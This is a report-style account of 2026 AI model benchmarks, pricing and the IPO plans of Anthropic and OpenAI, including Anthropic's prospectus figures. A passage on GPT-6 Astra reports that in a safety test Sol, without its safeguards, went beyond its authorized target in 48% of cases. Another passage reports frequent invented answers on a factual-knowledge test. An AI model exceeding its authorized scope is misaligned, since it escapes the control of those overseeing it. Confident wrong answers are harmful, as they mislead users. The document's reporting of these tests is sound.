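|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office tasks from 44 occupations (Elo) | 1,861 | 1,748 |
| AA-Briefcase, overall | Long office projects (Elo) | 1,720 | 1,505 |
| AA-Briefcase, presentation | How professional the finished files look (Elo) | 1,628 | 1,666 |
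| Coding Agent Index, July | Coding with each company's own tool | 67 | 67 |
| Coding Agent Index, September | The same, with harder tests | 60 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Hard command-line work | 49% | 39.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 30.2% | 7.8% |

Office work was Opus 5's clearest strength. Those GDPval-AA ratings imply that a judge would prefer its work to Sol's about two times in three. AA-Briefcase, a more demanding test, gives a model thousands of files from a simulated business project, such as chat logs, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The model has no internet access and can take up to 500 steps to produce a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Opus 5 met 58% of the fixed criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol. Sol's files looked better, and Sol still led every model on presentation in September.

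AI models grade these tests. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit any bias towards a company's own style. It says Opus 5 and Sol were two of the three models that compared finished work from September. The ratings are also relative, so they can change over time. Fable 5's GDPval-AA rating fell from 1,818 in mid-June to 1,747 on July 24.

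Sol scored 80 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index at its launch, and 15 days later it tied Opus 5 for first place at 67. The firm had presumably changed the tests in between, so the lower score is not evidence that Sol got worse. Opus 5 moved ahead of Sol in September, when the firm switched to a harder set of command-line tasks. Both models had scored about 89% on the older set, which left little room for a difference to appear.

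Sol was stronger in physics. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, Opus 5 matched Fable 5 but finished behind three OpenAI models, including Terra, which cost half as much per token.

Reviewers worried about Opus 5's tendency to invent facts. When it did not give the correct answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 50% of the time instead of saying it did not know. That was 14 points worse than Opus 4.8, which gave businesses a reason to be wary of switching. Sol's rate was much higher, at 92%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

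### Where outside results differ from the makers'

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and Artificial Analysis measured 49%. Anthropic's figure closely matches the public leaderboard, which uses Claude Code as the harness and allows five attempts per task. Artificial Analysis uses the simpler mini-SWE-agent and three attempts. Chance could explain much of the three-point gap, and Opus 5 may also do slightly better in Claude Code because Anthropic makes both.

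Zapier and Artificial Analysis also got similar results on AutomationBench, Zapier's test of business tasks. Zapier reported that Opus 5 completed 26% of the tasks, and Artificial Analysis measured 28.3% on a private set. Artificial Analysis's headline score is much higher for every model because it gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Sol gets 60% on that score, compared with 18.1% in Zapier's results.

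Estimates of Sol's cost relative to Fable 5 differ. OpenAI said that Sol came within a point of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index for roughly half the cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put it at one-third, based on $1.04 per task for Sol. Two weeks later, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave $1.54 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, which is closer to OpenAI's estimate. Neither model's price had changed in the meantime.

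The most likely explanation is that Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates cost per task. In June, it described the figure as a simple average over all tasks, but later described it as an average in which each test counts according to its weight in the index. That change would raise the figure for a model whose costs are concentrated in the heavily weighted tests. On either figure, Sol cost less than Opus 5, which averaged $2.03.

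### What one job costs

This example uses July prices and a hypothetical job in which a model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000.

- Opus 5 costs $1.00 for input and $1.25 for output, or **$2.25** in total.
- Sol costs $1.00 for input and $1.50 for output, or **$2.50**.
- Fable 5 costs $2.00 for input and $2.50 for output, or **$4.50**.

Opus 5 is the cheapest in this example only because all three models are assumed to produce the same number of output tokens. If Sol needs just 30,000, its cost falls to $1.90. Sol and Opus 5 cost the same when Sol uses about 42,000 output tokens, 17% fewer than Opus 5. After OpenAI cut its prices on August 21, Sol was cheaper even at equal length, at $1.80.

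In practice, GPT-5.6 Sol produced far less text. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the two models on the Intelligence Index at every effort level, using Sol's reduced price.

| Effort | Opus 5: score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Sol: score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | 15,000 | $1.10 | 33 | 4,000 | $0.26 |
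| Medium | 45 | 29,000 | $2.19 | 39 | 8,000 | $0.50 |
| High | 48 | 46,000 | $3.61 | 42 | 13,000 | $0.81 |
| Extra high | 50 | 61,000 | $4.88 | 44 | 20,000 | $1.18 |
| Max | 51 | 73,000 | $5.86 | 47 | 29,000 | $1.99 |

Opus 5 scores higher at every effort level, but this is a poor guide for a buyer because the two models do very different amounts of work at the same level. Comparing costs at equal scores is fairer. Both models can score 39, which costs $1.10 with Opus 5 and 50 cents with Sol. Opus 5 at medium effort writes about as many tokens and costs about as much as Sol at max, but scores two points lower. Opus 5 exceeds Sol's best score only at high effort and above. Scoring one point above Sol's best costs $1.62 more per task, and scoring four points above it costs $3.87 more.

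The price cut accounts for little of this. Sol's launch prices were 25% to 50% higher than its September prices, depending on the type of token, so the same work at max would have cost $2.50 to $3, still only about half of what Opus 5 cost.

Output also made up less of these bills than in the illustrative job. At list prices, 73,000 output tokens cost $1.83, less than a third of Opus 5's $5.86 bill, and the proportion for Sol was similar. Most of the money went on input text, which the models read repeatedly.

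Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Fable 5. On AA-Briefcase it cost $17.79 per task at max effort, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5, and at high effort it cost $10.41 and still beat Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, there was no reason to buy Terra at launch prices for the work in the index, because some setting of Luna or Sol was always at least as good for the same price or less.

### Waiting times and users' advice

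Both models were slow at their highest settings. Opus 5 at max took an average of 36 minutes for an AA-Briefcase task, 50% longer than Opus 4.8, mainly because it took 103 turns instead of 55. High effort cut that to just under 26 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis. Sol wrote faster, at 73 tokens a second compared with 54 for Opus 5, but the blogger Dubach found in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* that Sol at max spent about 146 seconds thinking before it wrote anything.

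Dubach called medium effort the obvious bargain for Sol. He saw a case for using high effort on difficult tasks, but little reason to go higher, since max effort cost more than twice as much as high effort and scored four points more on the index.

Extra effort could make Opus 5 worse. The testing firm Vals.ai had it build software at all five effort settings. The score rose from 76.7% at low to 89.8% at high, then slipped to just over 88% at the two most expensive settings, where Vals.ai found that the model wrote more complicated programs with more mistakes. The Decoder reported that high also beat max on Terminal-Bench 2.1, because the model ran short of time at max. These results support Anthropic's choice of high as the default. They also mean that the max scores in launch announcements can come from a setting that is worse for programming than high.

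Willison reported less scientific evidence of how much a model's work varies from one attempt to the next. When he had Opus 5 draw a pelican, the first drawing had a bicycle without wheels, and the second was better.

### Six weeks at the top

Opus 5 was still first on August 6, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of its tests and Opus 5's score rose to 63. It led the index for six weeks at most. By September 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was first, with a score of 66 on the same version of the index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second.

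OpenAI had released Astra on September 3 at a list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5 and twice as much as Opus 5. Astra scored 53 on the September index, and Opus 5 scored 51. Astra also cost 44% less per task, at $3.26, because it wrote little more than a third as many tokens. Fable 5.1 also scored 53, at $7.63 per task. Until Astra's release, a customer could justify paying more for Opus 5 than for Sol because Opus 5 did better work, but that argument no longer held, at least for the average task.

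Opus 5's biggest lead may have disappeared at the same time. In a testimonial for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. OpenAI also reported that, in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did.

Astra scored lower than Sol on some tests. Its GDPval-AA rating was about 45 points lower, and it used about half as many turns on those tasks. On the coding test DeepSWE, Astra scored 68% and Sol scored 72%.

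Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 later in September. It charged $4 and $20 per million tokens, the same as Sol's reduced price, and said the new model matched Fable 5.1 on most work. Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, so customers who had chosen Opus 5 to avoid blocked requests lost some of that advantage by upgrading. In Anthropic's benchmark tests, Opus 5 served as the fallback when the safeguards stopped Opus 5.5 on a biology or AI development task.

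### The standing in November

By mid-November both companies had again released newer models. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65, and on November 17 it ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also gave OpenAI most of the positions where no rival scored higher for the same money. Much as in July, Anthropic was narrowly ahead on ability and OpenAI on cost.

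Artificial Analysis had changed the index several times since July, so Fable 5.2's score of 65 is not directly comparable with the 61 that put Opus 5 first four months earlier.

| Version | In use | Opus 5 | Sol | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June to August | 61 | 59 | – | – |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | 63 | 61 | 66 | similar to Sol |
| 4.3 | September to October | 51 | 47 | 53 | 53 |
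| 5.0 | From October | 44 | – | – | 57 |

Fable 5.2's score of 65 can fairly be compared only with Opus 5's 44, a gap of 21 points, but even that gap depends on the choice of tests. Astra's lead over Opus 5 grew from two points on version 4.3 to 13 on version 5.0. That version dropped GDPval-AA, on which Opus 5 was strong and Astra relatively weak, and gave 15% of the weight to new command-line tasks in science. Opus 5 solved only 30% of those tasks on the public leaderboard.

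Artificial Analysis's verdict on GPT-6 Astra changed within a week as the firm changed its tests. At Astra's launch, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported the firm's finding that the model performed about as well as Sol. Astra scored four points higher than Sol the next day on version 4.2 of the tests, and six points higher by September 9 on version 4.3.

Artificial Analysis (2026) made the changes because the best models were close to the maximum score on one of the science tests, and because it wanted more questions that AI companies could not see in advance. Private material rose from 20% of the index in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. The harder index better separates the newest models, but it cannot show how much models have improved since the summer unless the firm also runs the older ones on it.

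Artificial Analysis did rerun Opus 5, which scored 44 in November, exactly the median for models in its price range. Each task cost $11.82 and took 25.5 minutes, about twice the median time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had also replaced by then, scored 13 points higher, at $6.24 and about 19 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Opus 5 fifteenth on one of the office-work rankings it had led in July, counting some models more than once at different effort levels.

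## May to September 2026: Anthropic meets investors while OpenAI puts off its listing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to sell shares to the public that fall. By mid-September, Anthropic was considering a sale of as much as $100 billion, which would be the largest ever, and OpenAI had put off its own until at least 2027. Anthropic launched Opus 5 just as its banks were setting up meetings with investors. It may have timed the launch with those meetings in mind, but its plan for a fall sale was already four months old, and it was releasing models about every 25 days.

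### Almost a trillion dollars in private hands

At the end of May, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Has Filed For An IPO* (2026). The total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Anthropic said it would spend the money on computing capacity, its Claude products and safety research.

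The round valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cites lower figures from the New York Times, $900 billion for Anthropic and $730 billion for OpenAI. Each is lower by exactly the amount the company raised, so the Times was evidently leaving out the new money.

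On June 1, days after the round, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft with the SEC. It said the filing gave it "the option to go public" and that a sale would depend on market conditions and other factors. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had also filed confidentially, according to 钛媒体's *消息称OpenAI倾向于等到2027年再进行IPO*. The Miami Herald dated OpenAI's filing to late May. The two dates could both be right, since a company can submit a draft before announcing it. If so, OpenAI filed slightly before Anthropic.

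### SpaceX tests the market

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, went public in June and raised $75 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO. Its banks also used their option to sell extra shares, which brought the total to $86.2 billion, according to Bloomberg data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026). SpaceX was valued at $1.77 trillion, so investors bought only about 5% of the company.

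Anthropic's banks had a direct interest in the result of the SpaceX sale. Before the sale, Pau and Muppidi, citing unnamed sources, reported in The Information article *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter* that bankers competing for Anthropic's business expected it to raise more than $60 billion. SpaceX then raised even more than that in a single offering.

Its shares then fell 24%, from a high of $202 the previous week to $153 at the close on June 25, according to 杨 (2026), in *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年*, a retelling of a New York Times report. The fall gave investors a reason to be wary of the next giant technology offering.

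Companies still raised large sums on the US stock market. In July the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in its first US share sale. By August 19, companies had raised $160.6 billion in US IPOs in 2026, more than half of it in SpaceX's. The full-year record was $195.2 billion, set in 2021. An Anthropic sale as large as SpaceX's would take the 2026 total well past that.

### What Anthropic told investors

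Reports of a fall listing go back at least to March 27, when Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) cited unnamed people on Anthropic's early discussions with Wall Street banks. The target was still October on July 15, when news came out that the banks were arranging for Anthropic's executives to meet large investors over the coming weeks.

It is unclear which outlet broke that news. *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026) credited CNBC, while *Anthropic筹备投资者会议，市场最快10月迎来“超级IPO”* (鲍) credited a Bloomberg report from the same day that relied on unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson did not comment. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were leading the work.

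CNBC reported on August 13, three weeks after the Opus 5 launch, that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was leading the meetings with potential investors. According to International Business Times's summary of the story, the conversations were high-level and covered Anthropic's models, market position and management. Anthropic had not discussed its valuation and had no official timetable for a listing. The meetings had not covered specific financial information either, according to 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 잠재적 투자자들과 만나 IPO 초기 회의*.

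Some analysts already expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion, though International Business Times stressed that the figure did not come from the company. On August 21, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Rao's briefings had avoided the subject of valuation. But the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the conversations, that Anthropic's bankers had told potential investors the offering could value the company at about $2 trillion. Both reports could be true if Rao left the subject to the banks.

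A valuation of $2 trillion was about double the May figure, but investors also expected revenue to double. In May, they valued Anthropic at about 20 times its $47 billion run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from a shorter period. Two trillion dollars would be 31 times the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic reached at the end of July. TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026) reported that investors expected $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year, which would make the multiple 17 to 20, no higher than in May. Buyers at $2 trillion would therefore be paying for five months of very fast growth that had not happened yet.

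Investors had some doubts about that growth. People familiar with the meetings told CNBC that Rao had answered questions about competition, pressure on Anthropic's profit margins from open models, and how a slowdown in data center construction would affect the company. The risk of a slowdown was partly political. In a Gallup survey published in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and people familiar with the prospectus expected it to list that opposition as a key risk.

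Anthropic's executives argued that better models would let the company keep charging a premium, according to the New York Times. Ramp's data on 70,000 companies showed that Fable 5 had leveled off at about 11% of what they spent on Anthropic's tools. The cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken it within a month of launching. Miles Clements of Accel, which has invested almost $1 billion in Anthropic, told the Financial Times that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". That fits the executives' argument badly if the premium depends on having the very best model, but rather better if Anthropic can charge more than most rivals for a good one, as it was doing with Opus 5.

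### A date that kept moving

On August 21, Bloomberg's sources said Anthropic might publish its prospectus by the end of the month. On September 3, The Information wrote in *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know* that it expected the prospectus after Labor Day, September 7. The next day a Reuters story, published by Gulf Times as *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026), reported another delay. People familiar with the matter expected the prospectus in late September and the formal marketing in mid-October at the earliest. Anthropic would then complete the listing days before the midterm elections on November 3.

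Anthropic and its banks declined to comment, and the sources warned that the plan could change again. Reuters gave no reason for the delay but noted that companies often adjust their IPO schedules. Before publishing its prospectus, Anthropic wanted to finish arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan it could draw on and repay as needed. It had originally sought about $10 billion. Analysts, including some at the lending banks, would then meet the company. Companies usually wait a few weeks after those meetings before publishing a prospectus, but one person expected Anthropic to need less time because the analysts already knew it well.

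Nothing in this suggests that demand had weakened. Ten days later, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) cited a Business Insider report that Anthropic had chosen the Nasdaq and was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion by the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. These talks were preliminary, and the sources were again unnamed.

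Anthropic missed the September schedule too. Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on October 26. A company must wait 15 days after filing publicly before it starts formal marketing, so the earliest possible start was November 10, a week after the elections.

### OpenAI steps back

In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was preparing to go public in the fourth quarter, had begun informal talks with banks and was hiring finance executives. The company was reportedly hurrying to list before Anthropic, although it did not expect to make a profit until 2030.

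OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was more cautious. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* described what seemed to be her case for waiting. An extra year would help revenue catch up with OpenAI's infrastructure commitments. It would also give the company time to prepare for public reporting and to resolve or contain its legal fight with Musk, who wanted a court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

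On June 25, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. The newspaper cited three unnamed sources, according to 钛媒体. OpenAI's advisers had told Altman that he could wait until 2027 to list at $1 trillion or accept a lower valuation to list sooner. Altman ruled out any change to the $1 trillion target, according to one person who had been in contact with him.

SpaceX's falling share price was the most immediate reason for the delay. Technology shares were also dragging down the wider market, and investors were questioning whether AI companies could deliver what they had promised. Two people told the Times that OpenAI's advisers had warned within the past week that ordinary investors might not be keen to buy its shares. Other accounts focused more on the company itself. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* mentioned OpenAI's growing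 losses, and 钛媒体's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* mentioned its unusual corporate structure.

The trillion-dollar target was only 17% above OpenAI's last private valuation, counting the money it received in March. Quartz (2026) described the target as nearly $270 billion above that valuation, but used the figure from before the March investment. OpenAI's advisers apparently doubted that public investors would pay even slightly more than private investors had paid three months earlier.

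The Miami Herald named OpenAI's banks as Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and JPMorgan, and Reuters named the same four as working for Anthropic. Less than three weeks after OpenAI's plan to wait became public, banks working for both companies were arranging investor meetings for Anthropic. Different teams may have handled the two deals, but the banks evidently did not think SpaceX had closed the market to everyone, and OpenAI was probably harder to sell at the price Altman wanted.

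Altman confirmed the delay himself in an interview that Fortune published on September 12. He said an IPO now would be "ill-advised", which pushed the listing to at least 2027. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Altman said he agreed that the industry should pace itself so that society had time to adapt. *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts*, an article on the small news site Developments Today, described a Slack message in which Altman told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year" and presented the wait as caution about self-improving AI.

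That concern may be sincere, but it seems unlikely to be the original reason. The Times had reported the likely delay 11 weeks before Altman's interview, and its sources talked about share prices and valuation. Anthropic's leaders were voicing similar fears but kept preparing to sell shares. OpenAI has a draft filing with the SEC but has not announced a date for its listing, which would happen in 2027 at the earliest.

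### Going early or waiting

The two companies faced many of the same pressures, and the reported figures help explain why they responded differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Last private round | $65 billion in May | $122 billion in March |
| Valuation after that round | $965 billion | $852 billion |
| Valuation under discussion for an IPO | About $2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Revenue | More than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | About $13 billion in all of 2025, and $2 billion a month in 2026 |
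| Profit | First adjusted operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 | None expected until 2030 |

Anthropic's best argument for listing early was that it could do so before its revenue growth slowed. Its second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times the $787 million of a year earlier. It also beat the company's own forecast of $10.9 billion, which Fortune (2026) had reported at the beginning of June.

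OpenAI had started from a much larger base and was growing more slowly. It hoped to triple its 2025 revenue to about $39 billion in 2026, but at $2 billion a month it would bring in only $24 billion. Its number of users had also stalled at around 900 million, which surprised investors who had expected it to pass a billion easily. At a valuation of $1 trillion, buyers would be paying about 42 times annual revenue at that pace, compared with 31 times for Anthropic. The strongest argument for Altman's choice to wait is that another year of growth would make the price easier to defend.

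Losses are harder to compare. Bloomberg saw documents that put Anthropic's net loss for 2025 at almost $42 billion, about five times the previous year's. This is not directly comparable with its second-quarter profit, which was an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. Most of the loss cannot have been cash, because the prospectus later showed that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz traced a later loss of $80 billion to an accounting rule under which certain notes add to the company's losses on paper as its value rises. The 2025 loss may have had a similar cause.

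The cost of computing pushed both companies towards the public markets. Anthropic signed $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months through August, according to a report by The Information that Randall cites. That is eight times what it raised in May. One of the deals, with SpaceX, could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years. Anthropic did not urgently need cash in the summer, but even funding rounds as large as May's could not cover these commitments for long. It would need a larger source of money unless its revenue paid for them.

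OpenAI had huge commitments too, and an IBTimes UK headline referred to a "$600 billion risk". Friar saw the gap between those commitments and OpenAI's revenue as a reason to wait, while PitchBook's analysts saw it as a reason not to. PitchBook's *OpenAI: The IPO that cannot afford to wait* (2026) scored the company's governance at 3 out of 10 and its capital efficiency at 4, and forecast that its overall score of 4.2 would fall. It cited an additional $100 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud, the loss of coding and business customers, and a public disagreement between Altman and Friar over spending. If all of these problems got worse, OpenAI would have less to show investors later.

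OpenAI could take that risk because it had raised $122 billion privately in March and did not need the public's money in 2026. Anthropic could have waited too, but it had more to lose by waiting if the market fell. The Miami Herald argued for going first because the first company to list sets the benchmark investors use to value the others, and because enthusiasm for AI might fade before the second company lists. The Next Web added that the first company gets earlier access to the money that big funds set aside for such offerings. The second company, however, can see how the first one's shares perform before it sets its own price. OpenAI had already learned something from SpaceX's listing this way and could now learn from Anthropic's.

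The legal structure of each company also mattered to investors. Musk's lawsuit threatened the for-profit conversion on which an OpenAI share sale would depend. Anthropic was unusual in being a public benefit corporation with a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but its most pressing problem was keeping its founders in control after the sale. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, and The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing to give him and the other founders a new class of shares with extra votes.

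Going public also meant publishing full accounts. Anthropic could expect its growth to impress investors, even if it had to explain its 2025 loss. OpenAI would have had to publish its growing losses when its own advisers thought investors were skeptical. Disclosure would therefore probably help Anthropic's share price more than OpenAI's.

Anthropic had bad relations with the Trump administration, a big weakness that OpenAI mostly lacked. Before Lutnick's order took its best models off the market in June, Anthropic had said that a government move against it could jeopardize billions of dollars in revenue, according to Fortune. Investors in a fall IPO would have to accept the risk of another such order. Anthropic went ahead, and its run rate rose by $18 billion between May and July despite the interruption.

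Some investors might also have been wary of a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress. AI-related shares fell worldwide on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, did not think investors would necessarily hold the calls against the companies, because nobody was promising to stop training models, stop using more computing power or cancel an IPO. Anthropic's signed computing contracts suggest he was right.

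### Whether Anthropic timed Opus 5 for investors

Opus 5 came out on July 24, nine days after the reports that Anthropic's banks were setting up investor meetings. The company's models were one of the main subjects at those meetings. Opus 5 led a well-known independent index and cost half as much as Fable 5, which gave Rao good news to share, especially with investors who were worried about cheaper competitors.

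The plan for a share sale predated Opus 5, however. Bloomberg reported the October target in March, before Anthropic had released even the previous Opus model, and the target was the same in July, so if either influenced the other, the planned sale influenced the model.

Anthropic releases models so often that a coincidence is also quite likely. It had six launches between May and September, or about one every 25 days: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. At that rate, the chance of a launch in the nine days after a random date is roughly one in three. July 15 was only one of many dates in the IPO process that people could have linked to a new model.

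Anthropic's stated reasons for Opus 5 are enough to explain it. Customers had complained about Fable 5's cost and its refusals, and Opus 5 addressed both. OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to everyone fifteen days earlier and was advertising it as the cheaper choice, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to respond quickly whether or not it was planning to sell shares. The launch material doesn't mention investors, but companies rarely announce that they chose a launch date to please them, so the omission is weak evidence that investors had no influence on the date.

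Opus 5 was also not an obvious way to impress investors with revenue, because some of what businesses spent on it would probably otherwise have gone to the more expensive Fable 5. It could still have helped Anthropic's finances if it was cheaper to run or kept customers from leaving for OpenAI, but the Ramp data do not show either.

The best evidence of a link between the launch and the share sale is a Reuters report from September 19, two months later, that Anthropic planned to release a new model before the sale. Opus 5.5 came out the same month. This suggests that people close to the company were by then thinking about launches and the offering together. But the report was about a later model, at a time when Anthropic hoped to start marketing its shares within weeks. In July, the company had not yet discussed a price with investors or published a prospectus. If it had wanted a new model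 ready for the sale, it would, if anything, have had reason to launch later than July 24.

Anthropic skipped its biology trials with human experts for Opus 5, which could be a sign of a rushed launch. But the reason it gave, that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5, does not suggest that bankers had set a deadline.

Public dates show that the launch of Opus 5 and the meetings were close together, but not whether Anthropic chose July 24 because of the meetings. Internal release plans from before and after the banks began scheduling the meetings could answer that, particularly if the launch date had moved.

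## October to December 2026: Anthropic's prospectus and stock market debut

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. It showed how fast the company was growing and how much computing it had promised to pay for. On November 18, Anthropic set the price of its first public shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Also on November 18, critics accused Anthropic of racing to build the kind of AI it was warning against.

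### The slip to November

Anthropic had planned to file publicly in late September and start marketing in mid-October. At the end of September, Reuters reported the contents of a draft, and Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, wrote that the listing would probably come after the midterm elections on November 3. Anthropic filed publicly four weeks later and started its roadshow on November 10, the first day the 15-day rule allowed.

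The delay let buyers see more recent accounts. The October filing left the third quarter blank, although Anthropic had already given investors a revenue figure for it. Some people accused the company of hiding its results. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the required standard. By the time Anthropic set its share price, it had published figures for the nine months to September, which it could not have done in mid-October. It is unclear whether this was one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting.

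### Fast growth and a loss mostly on paper

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion.

Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When its valuation rises, Anthropic has to record the notes' higher value as a loss, even though it pays out nothing. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to notes and similar instruments. The same effect explains most of the $42 billion loss in 2025, $34 billion of which was an accounting charge, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina,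 2026).

Anthropic's business was close to breaking even in the first half, when operating expenses exceeded revenue by $693 million, compared with $2.14 billion a year earlier. In the second quarter, it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters it reported, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The $1.62 billion of "adjusted" operating income for the half leaves out pay in shares and some charitable gifts, which makes the business look more profitable than it was. Operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, but Franzen noted that Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments.

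Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

Revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year, barely more than the $65 billion run rate Anthropic had reached at the end of July. Investors had been hoping for $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it expected growth to slow and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

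### Computing bills that Anthropic cannot cancel

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments differ because they count different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud contracts, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Parekh put the total at about $800 billion, including $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion and reported that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70%) of that.

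Paid evenly over ten years, $441 billion would come to $44 billion a year, about double the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the second quarter. The early bills could be higher, since some of the largest contracts run for only five years. Anthropic also warned that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements.

According to Kahn, Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future work at the end of June, roughly a fortieth of what Anthropic itself could not avoid paying. About 80% of first-half revenue came from usage-based fees, and many customers could cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic was trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to companies that committed to a minimum spend over several years.

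The contracts secure computing capacity that might not be available if Anthropic waited for demand before reserving it. The company said cloud providers had sometimes been unable or unwilling to supply as much computing as it wanted. But the contracts will be worthwhile only if revenue keeps rising quickly. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", Anthropic wrote.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owed at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also resell its models. Amazon and Google were set to own more than a quarter of the company after the sale, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). They would therefore share in any loss if Anthropic could not pay, which may make them more willing to renegotiate.

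### Large customers

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which drew on Reuters' account of the draft prospectus. That is about $550 million each. Some investors guessed that the customers were the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools offer models from several companies, so if the guess is right, their users could switch to a rival's model without leaving the tool.

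Anthropic has since gained many more large customers. By September 30, 2026, about 11,900 businesses were each bringing in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, including about 250 that had brought in at least $10 million. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times that of all 2025, so even if the two biggest customers had doubled their spending, their share of revenue would have fallen.

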